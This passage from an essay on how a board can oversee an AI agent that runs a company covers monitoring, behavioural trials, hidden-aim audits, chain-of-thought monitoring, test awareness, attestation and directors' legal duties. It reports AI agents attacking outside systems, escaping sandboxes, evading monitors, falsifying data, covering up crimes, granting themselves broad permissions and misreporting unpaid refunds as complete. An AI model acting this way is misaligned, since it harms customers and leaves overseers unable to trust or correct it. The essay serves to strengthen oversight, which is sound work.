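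Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, with agents built on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simple log monitoring. Detection took 9.8 seconds longer without the audit agents and 13.4 seconds longer without the signed receipts. But the paper's figures contradict one another. Its results table implies a 45% reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring, while the text gives 12.4%. The time to stop a violation is 9.2 seconds in the table and about six in the text. The false-alarm rate is 9% in the table and under 7% in the text, and even the lower rate would be far too high for a monitor that checks single actions. Until somebody repeats the test, the paper is better treated as a proposal than as evidence that the design works.

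### Harm that no single action reveals

The wholesaler's agent may change a product's price by up to 3% without approval. If it raises every price by 0.2% a week, each change is far below the limit, but after a year prices are 11% higher and customers have paid several times more in price increases than they received in refunds. Dividing work among subagents can hide a problem in the same way. If twenty subagents each postpone 20 awkward refunds, each has a small, believable backlog, but 400 customers are waiting for their money.

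To find such patterns, a monitor has to compare totals over time and across subagents, for each customer, supplier and type of action. If it tracks 1,000 totals a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise ten false alarms a day, so the board should choose totals that correspond to its standing orders, such as the average price paid by customers who received the refund.

The Hugging Face incident shows that actions that look minor on their own can be part of a large coordinated effort. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. A monitor that followed one of the nine might have seen only an agent answering another agent's request. Even the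 researchers found single messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

### From the first alarm to discovery

OpenAI did receive warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
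| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

The break-in was detected nine days after it began, but OpenAI took 55 days from the first sightings in May to understand what its agents were doing. OpenAI's chronology shows that several people had noticed parts of the activity, although The Indian Express writes that it went on for two months without anyone realizing. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board. More alarms might not have helped, because nobody had connected the ones OpenAI already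 had.

OpenAI's standard system for reviewing agents' actions was not running in these tests. The company later applied it to some of the recorded runs and reports that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the runs knowing what had happened, and it doesn't say how often the system would have flagged harmless actions.

A monitor also can't detect wrong actions in work it never receives. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. At the lower figure, a monitor that catches 90% of the wrong actions it sees would catch about 68% of all wrong actions, if they are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity. That share could be lower if the agent knows which activity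 is unmonitored. The reviewers also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the estimate describes the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

At the wholesaler's spending limit of $20,000 a day, a 55-day lag would put $1.1 million at risk, even if the first alarm came within seconds. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The board can shorten the lag by sending every alarm about the agent to one person, including alarms that colleagues have dismissed, and by having the bank automatically reduce the agent's limit when an alarm goes unanswered for a working day.

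## Testing the agent itself

Audits and monitors examine work the agent has done or is doing. The wholesaler's directors also need to know how the agent will act on their next vote. They can learn something about that by testing the agent on invented cases.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose that by February 2027 the agent has carried out 40 resolutions and the auditor has found no violations. For another resolution of the same kind, the board could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below about 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072). But order 53 replaces the agent with another developer's model on 1 April and requires the agent to hand over its records and passwords. None of the first 40 orders gave the agent a reason to resist. An agent that meant to block its own replacement would still have paid the refunds, so the record doesn't help the board distinguish it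 from an obedient one. The record also covers only work that somebody checked, so it is poor evidence of what the agent does when it believes nobody will check.

Developers have similar trouble predicting their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company said recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

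### Trials with invented orders

A behavioral trial puts the agent in an invented situation and records what it does. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a trial close to a board's situation, in which twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent. Their standing instructions required any purchase above $1,000 to come from a vendor with a certain environmental certificate. Given a routine request, an agent recommended a certified vendor, but it abandoned the rule when a manager with a tight budget asked it to save money. Agents also broke the rule when a board policy put cost first, another agent had escaped an audit, or a user mentioned a deadline. How often this happened depended on the model, the wording of the rule and the kind of pressure.

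A board can therefore undermine one of its own orders by passing another. If the wholesaler's directors resolve in March to raise revenue by 5%, the agent may treat that as a reason to bring back the $30 fee. A useful test would be to give the agent both orders and check which it follows.

An agent can also be too obedient. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), an agent monitors employees' messages at a fictional firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The chief executive harms a whistleblower and asks the agent to delete the evidence. The paper reports that agents explicitly covered up the crime. The wholesaler's trials should therefore include some orders that the agent ought to refuse.

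OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed figures for two current models:

| What the trial measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety program's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past an access error or a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
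| Made an unauthorized transaction at work, without a policy on when to ask for approval | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed these trials to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that zero failures in one trial doesn't show that Astra respects limits elsewhere. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The wholesaler could test for this by answering its agent's request for approval with "Your message has been received."

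To find out whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, the auditor has to vary that condition. Suppose she runs a copy of the agent in a simulated company and counts how often it breaks a refund order:

| | The agent expects an audit | The agent expects no audit |
|---|---|---|
| The company can easily afford the refund | 1 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| The refund takes cash below the agent's target | 2 of 200 | 19 of 200 |

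In this invented example, the overall failure rate is 3%, but it rises to 9.5% when the agent has a reason to resist and expects no audit. An agent that misread the order or lacked the means to pay would fail about as often whether or not it expected an audit, so these results would point to disobedience.

### Searching for a hidden aim

A trial finds only the failures its designer thought to provoke, and an agent may have an aim that nobody thought of. To test whether investigators can find such an aim, researchers plant one in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its graders, even when this went against what the graders wanted, and to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three that found it could study the model's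 parameters and training data as well as question it, while the fourth could only send it questions. A company that rents a closed model has the same limited access as the fourth team.

Human teams can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, much as an operating agent might treat directors differently from customers. The team planted each behavior in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

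The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. That tool has another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text instead of as a conversation. In plain text, the suspect model may reveal things it learned to hide when answering questions. But some models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received training that specifically penalized confessions. The investigator succeeded with only 22.2% of these on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

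Suppose the wholesaler's directors think there is a 10% chance that their agent has a hidden aim, and an audit never reports an aim that isn't there. If the audit finds 58% of hidden aims, a clean result should lower their estimate to 4.5%. If it finds 22.2%, their estimate should fall only to 8%.

The program that marked the ten guesses had the right answer. A real audit would be harder in this respect, because an auditor who receives ten guesses about the wholesaler's agent has to find out which, if any, is true. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviors may be easier to find than aims that develop gradually in training. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator would probably do better.

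### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. It could show the wholesaler's auditor that the agent took "customers" to mean current customers, or that it knew 400 people were unpaid when it reported success. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this check valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

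GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI measured this by testing how well another model could work out what Astra had done from its chain of thought. Astra wrote less, and what it wrote often lacked the evidence the other model needed. When its reasoning was as long as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the gap disappeared.

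Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In OpenAI's comparison of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When told to think about anything except a quiz question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

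OpenAI also ordered the models to do a coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by switching off monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the chain of thought. A highly sensitive monitor that also covered the actions missed almost nothing. One exception was a run in which Astra sent a request to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted test. The wholesaler's auditor should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with its actions, and treat innocent-looking reasoning by itself as weak evidence that the agent behaved properly.

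These results come from a model told to evade the monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the monitor can still see the reasoning when a task requires the model to write it out. But fewer tasks now require this. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

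Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, and safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other developers might extend the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

### Reading internal states

Researchers can also study a model's internal activations, as the detector MCAIR does, so that they don't have to rely on what the model writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal states indicate it is aware that it is overstepping. Such evidence could help a board tell disobedience from a mistake.

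The tools are still unreliable. In *AuditBench*, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool, which adds a pattern of activations associated with honest answers, reduced success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to misalignment they did not have.

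Access is also an obstacle, as it is for MCAIR, and testers may not even be able to read the model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, evaluated Astra for OpenAI but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought for comparison. A wholesaler that rents a model would probably have to pay an outside evaluator with better access to the model than it has.

### Models that recognize a test

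A trial is informative only if the agent would act the same way in real work. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The rate of covert actions in their trials fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

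This suspicion appears more often in later models' outputs. OpenAI reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting, and in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in them were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Anthropic found significantly more stated suspicion in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

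The newest case is Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine the model. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 may respect limits better than its predecessors, or it may be better at noticing an artificial sandbox, and the escape rates alone don't show which. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

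If an agent recognizes a share a of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the violation rate in the rest is the observed rate divided by 1 − a. An observed rate of 1% means 2% in the rest if the agent recognizes half of the trials, and 20% if it recognizes 95%. The auditor doesn't know a, but the share of trials in which the agent writes down a suspicion gives her a rough minimum, because it may recognize other tests without saying so. Different measurements of suspicion can also conflict. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more stated suspicion in that model than in its recent predecessors, while the company's automated auditing tool indicated less.

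Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic examined activations for signs that the model thought it was in a test without saying so, then studied what happened when it suppressed them. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behavior rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Suppressing activations could also disturb the model in other ways, so the increase may not reflect how it behaves in real work.

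### Is the tested agent the one at work?

Test results apply to the wholesaler only if its agent has the same model, instructions and tools as the one in the test. Instructions alone can change the results. In the last two rows of OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was about a fifth as high with a policy on when to ask for approval as without one.

A board also can't tell from a model's name which model will produce each answer or which version evaluators tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's safeguards block, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. An agent built on Fable could therefore receive some answers from a model that nobody tested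 in that job. Evaluators may also test a different version from the one on sale. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the organization METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Attestation, the signed proof of which model is running, works roughly like this:

1. A secure part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads. The program then computes fingerprints of the model's parameters and standing instructions.
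2. The auditor sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the version she tested.

A valid result shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software. It doesn't show that the model obeys orders. It also doesn't show that the wholesaler's answers come from that machine, unless the machine signs each answer. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to forge the proof. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Attestation also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which a company renting a closed model may not get.

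An auditor can test statistically, without a special chip, whether the working agent's model matches a trusted copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times and compares how often each answer occurs. Suppose the trusted copy answers "hold the payment" 80% of the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. With ten answers from each, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. With 100 from each, the difference is more than three times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the models differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more general version of this test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had published. Such differences can have an innocent cause, for example if the provider compressed the model to save money.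 A match shows only that the answers agree on the prompts tested. A model that behaves differently once in 10,000 cases would probably pass, and so would a provider that recognized the test prompts and sent them to the genuine model.

An update can invalidate these results to different degrees:

| What changes | Attestation | Statistical check | Behavioral trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The board must approve a new fingerprint | The auditor needs a new reference sample | Repeat them all |
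| The standing instructions | A new fingerprint, if the proof covers instructions | Still valid if the prompts didn't include the instructions | Repeat them all |
| A tool | A new fingerprint, if the proof covers tools | Still valid for the model | Repeat those that could involve the tool |
| The agent's memory | Usually no change, because the proof doesn't cover it | Still valid for the model | Repeat them regularly with the current memory |

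An agent's memory is easy to overlook because it changes every day without anyone installing an update. A test on a fresh copy in December is weak evidence of how the agent will behave once its notes contain six months of supplier disputes.

### When the agent controls what the board sees

All of these tests rely on something that people can observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) considers what happens if an AI system can also control the observations. In its example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera.

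The system contains a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system picks actions whose forecast video the owner would rate highly. Letting a thief take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera produces the same video as stopping the thief, so the owner gives both the same high rating. To make accurate forecasts, the predictor probably has to represent somewhere in its activations that the diamond is gone. Information that the system has but doesn't report is called latent knowledge.

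The owner could train a reporter, an additional program that reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But she can train it only on cases where she knows the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. One translates the information in the activations into an answer, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They differ only when the video fools the person, and the training contains no such cases, so the owner can't tell from the training results which reporter she has.

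Extra cameras would expose a crude trick, but a sufficiently capable system could tamper with those too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several training methods, such as favoring simpler reporters, and for each described a case in which it might still produce the wrong reporter. Their failure to find a method that works even in the worst case means that correct answers to questions the owner can check don't guarantee correct answers to the rest, though it doesn't mean that most reporters would give misleading answers.

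The wholesaler's board can check what its agent did against the bank's file and the customers' replies. The agent can't edit the bank's records, so this outside evidence can still settle whether 12,000 customers received $30. Verification becomes a more serious problem if the agent negotiates contracts that no director understands and also chooses the experts who explain them.

### Companies whose figures look good

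Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* applies this concern to a whole economy. AI systems run factories, shipping and investment, and other AI systems audit them. People discover some deceptions and respond with better monitoring and training. These fixes work for a while, but the systems become harder to understand, and people rely increasingly on instruments to judge them. Eventually the systems control the instruments too, and the records look excellent while people lose control.

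Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Companies that replace their managers with it outcompete the others, and these automated companies increasingly trade among themselves. Their directors can't follow the business but see profits rising, and a company that slowed down to let its board keep up would lose to its rivals. By the time people are certain that the companies are using up resources humans need to live, it is too late to stop them. In *Looking back from 2041*, another imagined history, many companies also keep a human board after effectively no humans remain in management.

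Evidence that the agents don't control could expose the problem in Christiano's story, where the figures are false. An honest audit wouldn't expose the problem in Critch's story, because the profits are real. The wholesaler's board can partly protect itself by voting on what it wants besides profit and measuring that too, but it can't remove competitive pressure on its own.

Neither story is evidence that such a future is likely. Both require banks, customers, regulators and rival companies to fail as checks at roughly the same time. In July 2026, an outside party did provide a warning: Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. The stories describe how that protection could disappear if outside parties came to rely on similar agents.

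### Copying and replaying an executive

The case for optimism rests on copying an AI executive, which no board can do with a human one. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that companies staffed by AI would have an enormous advantage because they could copy their best workers and managers. Copies of one chief executive could review every decision, and Patel writes that such a company would have "no principal-agent problem" among its employees. He is 25% confident that the essay is roughly right. In a footnote, he concedes that the problem would get worse between the AI staff, who know everything about the company, and outside shareholders, who know "roughly nothing".

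Copying the agent could serve as a check on it, though Patel doesn't propose this. Suppose the agent decides on 12 December to hold 20 refunds. The auditor could run the decision 1,000 times on copies of the agent restored from that morning, changing only the company's cash balance. Unlike a human executive interviewed repeatedly, the copies would not remember earlier runs. If they hold the refunds only when cash is short, the auditor learns that the decision depends on cash, which the agent might not have mentioned in its own explanation.

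Testers can run an agent thousands of times, which they can't do with a person, and this can reveal rare behavior. In one of Apollo's trials, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have missed this about 84% of the time. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the models continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). In one of the flagged runs, an employee had asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for software checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the requirement to approve each action.

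The replays were realistic but not perfect. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays. That is far below the rates in Apollo's invented situations, which suggests that the wholesaler should build its trials from its own past work where it can.

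Replaying the same situation many times also adds less information than the number of runs suggests. If an auditor runs each of ten situations 100 times, and the results within a situation have a correlation of 0.1, her 1,000 runs give about as much information as 92 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1)). She would learn more by running 1,000 different situations once each. To learn how the agent handles any one situation, though, she needs several runs, because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same point. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran each model through their simulated company three times with the same random seed.

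Copies also share the original's faults. If the agent recognizes a test and behaves well because of it, a thousand copies will probably do the same. The company should delete the copies after testing. Patel expects AI firms to merge what their copies learn back into a central model, and a firm that did this with test copies would teach its agent what the auditor looks for.

Replay therefore doesn't solve the problem of the vault. A thousand copies asked whether the refunds are complete could all say what the auditor would believe, so their agreement would be almost no evidence that the refunds were paid. But the agent has to know what the auditor can see to do this reliably. Suppose she obtains the bank's file, tells half of the copies that she has it, and tells the other half that the bank can't supply it. If the first group reports that 11,951 customers have been paid and the second reports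 12,000, she has caught the agent fitting its report to what she can check. This test works only while she can hold evidence that the agent doesn't know about.

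## The board's legal duties and what it does when a check fails

Suppose the operating agent reports that all 12,000 refunds are complete. In the January audit, the auditor compares the bank's file with the customer list and finds that 240 customers, owed $7,200 in total, received nothing. The directors have to pay those customers, and if a shareholder sues, they may also have to show a court that they supervised the agent in good faith.

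### The duty to keep watch and respond to warnings

Delaware is the most important state for US company law. In 2022 it was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Under its oversight rule, which comes from *Caremark* (1996), directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

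A shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this rule but dismissed a claim against the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties over weak controls on money laundering. The bank had a reasonable reporting system, and its directors had not knowingly disregarded warnings.

Courts look more closely at how a board oversees risks that are critical to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and the court let the lawsuit go ahead.

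In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI can become a critical risk when a company's core operations depend on it. This applies to a company run by an AI agent. Matera thinks the legal standard stays the same but directors will have to prove their good faith differently, for instance with minutes of real discussions and records of regular reviews. He also identifies a newer kind of warning, a sign that the monitoring has stopped working, such as a fall in the number of alerts or a conflict between an AI system's output and outside evidence.

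The 240 missing refunds are a warning of this kind. The directors did nothing wrong by not knowing about them in December. But if they read the auditor's letter and do nothing, a court could infer that they consciously disregarded the warning.

A board can meet this standard and still know very little. *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose AI system detects only 40% of possible illegal payments. Its directors might escape liability because they did have a system. How the courts will treat such cases is uncertain, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

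Delaware's courts have also extended the oversight duty to officers, in a case about McDonald's, so a human chief executive shares the duty and shareholders can sue her. When an AI agent runs the company, more of the responsibility rests on the directors because shareholders can't sue the agent.

### Can directors rely on an agent's report?

Traditionally, according to the Hoover Institution, a board may rely on the information management gives it unless there are warning signs. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on any other "person" whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert on the matter.

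Mojica argues that an AI system fits none of these categories and that Delaware's legislature should change the law. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, concludes that directors may still use AI analysis, but they must rely on the people who use the AI and validate its work. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that such reliance typically requires a manager clearly responsible for the system, regular reports to the board, periodic reviews and a way to escalate problems.

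A post in the National Law Review takes the opposite view of a similar rule in California. It suggests that the state's corporations code defines "person" so loosely that a director could argue an AI system is one. The post supports this with a line about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so it is better read as a complaint about loose drafting than as legal advice.

The wholesaler's directors could also argue that the agent's log is one of the company's records, which section 141(e) covers separately. That argument is untested. Mojica finds that every case under the section so far has concerned information that people gathered and produced.

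The statute's wording best fits the view that directors may rely only on information that comes through a person, but a company without human managers may have no such person. The wholesaler does have its auditor, an outside expert whom the board chose with care and who got the bank's file directly. Its directors have a good claim to protection if they rely on her letter, but a poor one if they rely on the agent's sentence "All 12,000 refunds are complete."

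### A stricter rule in Australia

Australian law requires more of directors who rely on others. Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, explains in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that directors may rely on information that an employee or expert prepared, but the statute protects them only if they also assess it independently. A director must be a human being of at least 18. Directors may delegate their powers to an employee or "any other person", but Bell concludes that they cannot delegate them to AI.

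Bell asks how directors could assess an AI system's advice when they can't know its data or reasoning. Not knowing these is less of an obstacle for the refunds, because the bank's file shows the result regardless of the agent's reasoning. It is a serious obstacle if the agent advises the board to enter a new market.

The wholesaler might try to avoid the problem by appointing a human chief executive who passes every task to the agent. Bell leaves open whether a court would treat that as a forbidden delegation to AI. He was giving a lecture, not a judgment, and put many of these points as questions. Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) connects his analysis with a 2024 essay by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale professors, who argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

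### What a person must still sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An officer must also sign a company's federal tax return under penalty of perjury, so the wholesaler needs a human officer even if it isn't a public company.

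In Australia, not understanding a company's accounts is no defense for a director who approves them. In the *Healey* case of 2011, the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The judge accepted that directors may let others prepare the accounts, but held that they must understand the contents themselves and question the figures where necessary. If an AI agent prepares the wholesaler's accounts, the person who signs them should therefore see the evidence behind the figures as well as the agent's summary.

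### Rules on logs and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that its expectations of oversight and traceability change the conditions under which courts assess directors' judgment. The Act's main requirements on logs and human oversight cover high-risk systems. These include AI that selects job applicants, helps decide on dismissals or assesses a private person's credit, as well as safety components in certain regulated products.

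A high-risk system must record events automatically, and people must be able to override and stop it. A company that uses one must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

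Paying refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, would probably count as high-risk if it were used in the EU.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, addressed AI agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report. FINRA lists the risks that an agent acts without human approval, exceeds its authority, or takes so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as a warning against setting up an AI system and then forgetting about it.

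*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's FINRA publication on agents, states that it creates no new requirements and that existing ones continue to apply. FINRA has no authority over the wholesaler, which is not a broker, but a record of model versions would help the wholesaler too. Without one, the auditor couldn't tell whether the 240 failures began with an update.

### A company without a board

Delaware may go further and allow companies with no directors. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage. It would have one owner, called a member, who must keep it adequately funded. The company would have to log its activities and tell those it deals with that it is a test entity. State officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The member would be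 liable for its debts only if they underfunded it or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law.

Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that a legal identity gives courts a definite target for claims, and that a ban would push such businesses offshore. Critics doubt that the state has settled who would be responsible for the harm. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the law professor Christopher Bruner says there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the consequences. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, James Comer, who chairs the committee, fears that the entity would protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility.

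The bill was still pending on 30 November 2026, and the legislature returns in January. If the bill passes, the member of such a company would face much the same problem as the wholesaler's board, but with no fellow directors to share the work.

### What happened to the 240 refunds

Before anyone questions the agent, the auditor should secure the records. She asks the bank, the email provider, the model's provider and the firm that runs the recorder to save everything since 1 December. She also copies the agent's memory, instructions and model version, because questioning it about the missing refunds would change its memory and make later replays less reliable.

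The directors should keep their own messages too. Better Boards describes *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware case in which a chief executive went against his lawyers' warnings and followed a strategy he had developed with ChatGPT. He then deleted the chat logs, but the chatbot's output still became evidence against him at trial.

The auditor then has to establish whether the agent was unable to pay, misunderstood the order or disobeyed it. A single shortfall can have several causes, so she sorts the customers by what the records show:

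| Customers | What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | The card refund failed, and the payment system then rejected the agent's bank transfers | Inability |
| 78 | The agent took two customers at the same address for one and paid only one of them | Misunderstanding |
| 12 | The agent reported the refund as paid, but neither the log nor the bank shows an attempt | Possibly disobedience |

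The last 12 customers are owed only $360, but their missing payments should worry the board most. The agent may have deliberately withheld the money, or it may have lost track of whom it had paid and reported success out of habit. Replaying the decision on copies of the agent may help the auditor tell which happened.

The problem may extend beyond the 240 refunds. A subagent that merges customers who share an address could also send only one of them a safety notice about a faulty heater. The auditor should review everything that subagent has done since outside evidence last confirmed its work, which may be long before the first known failure.

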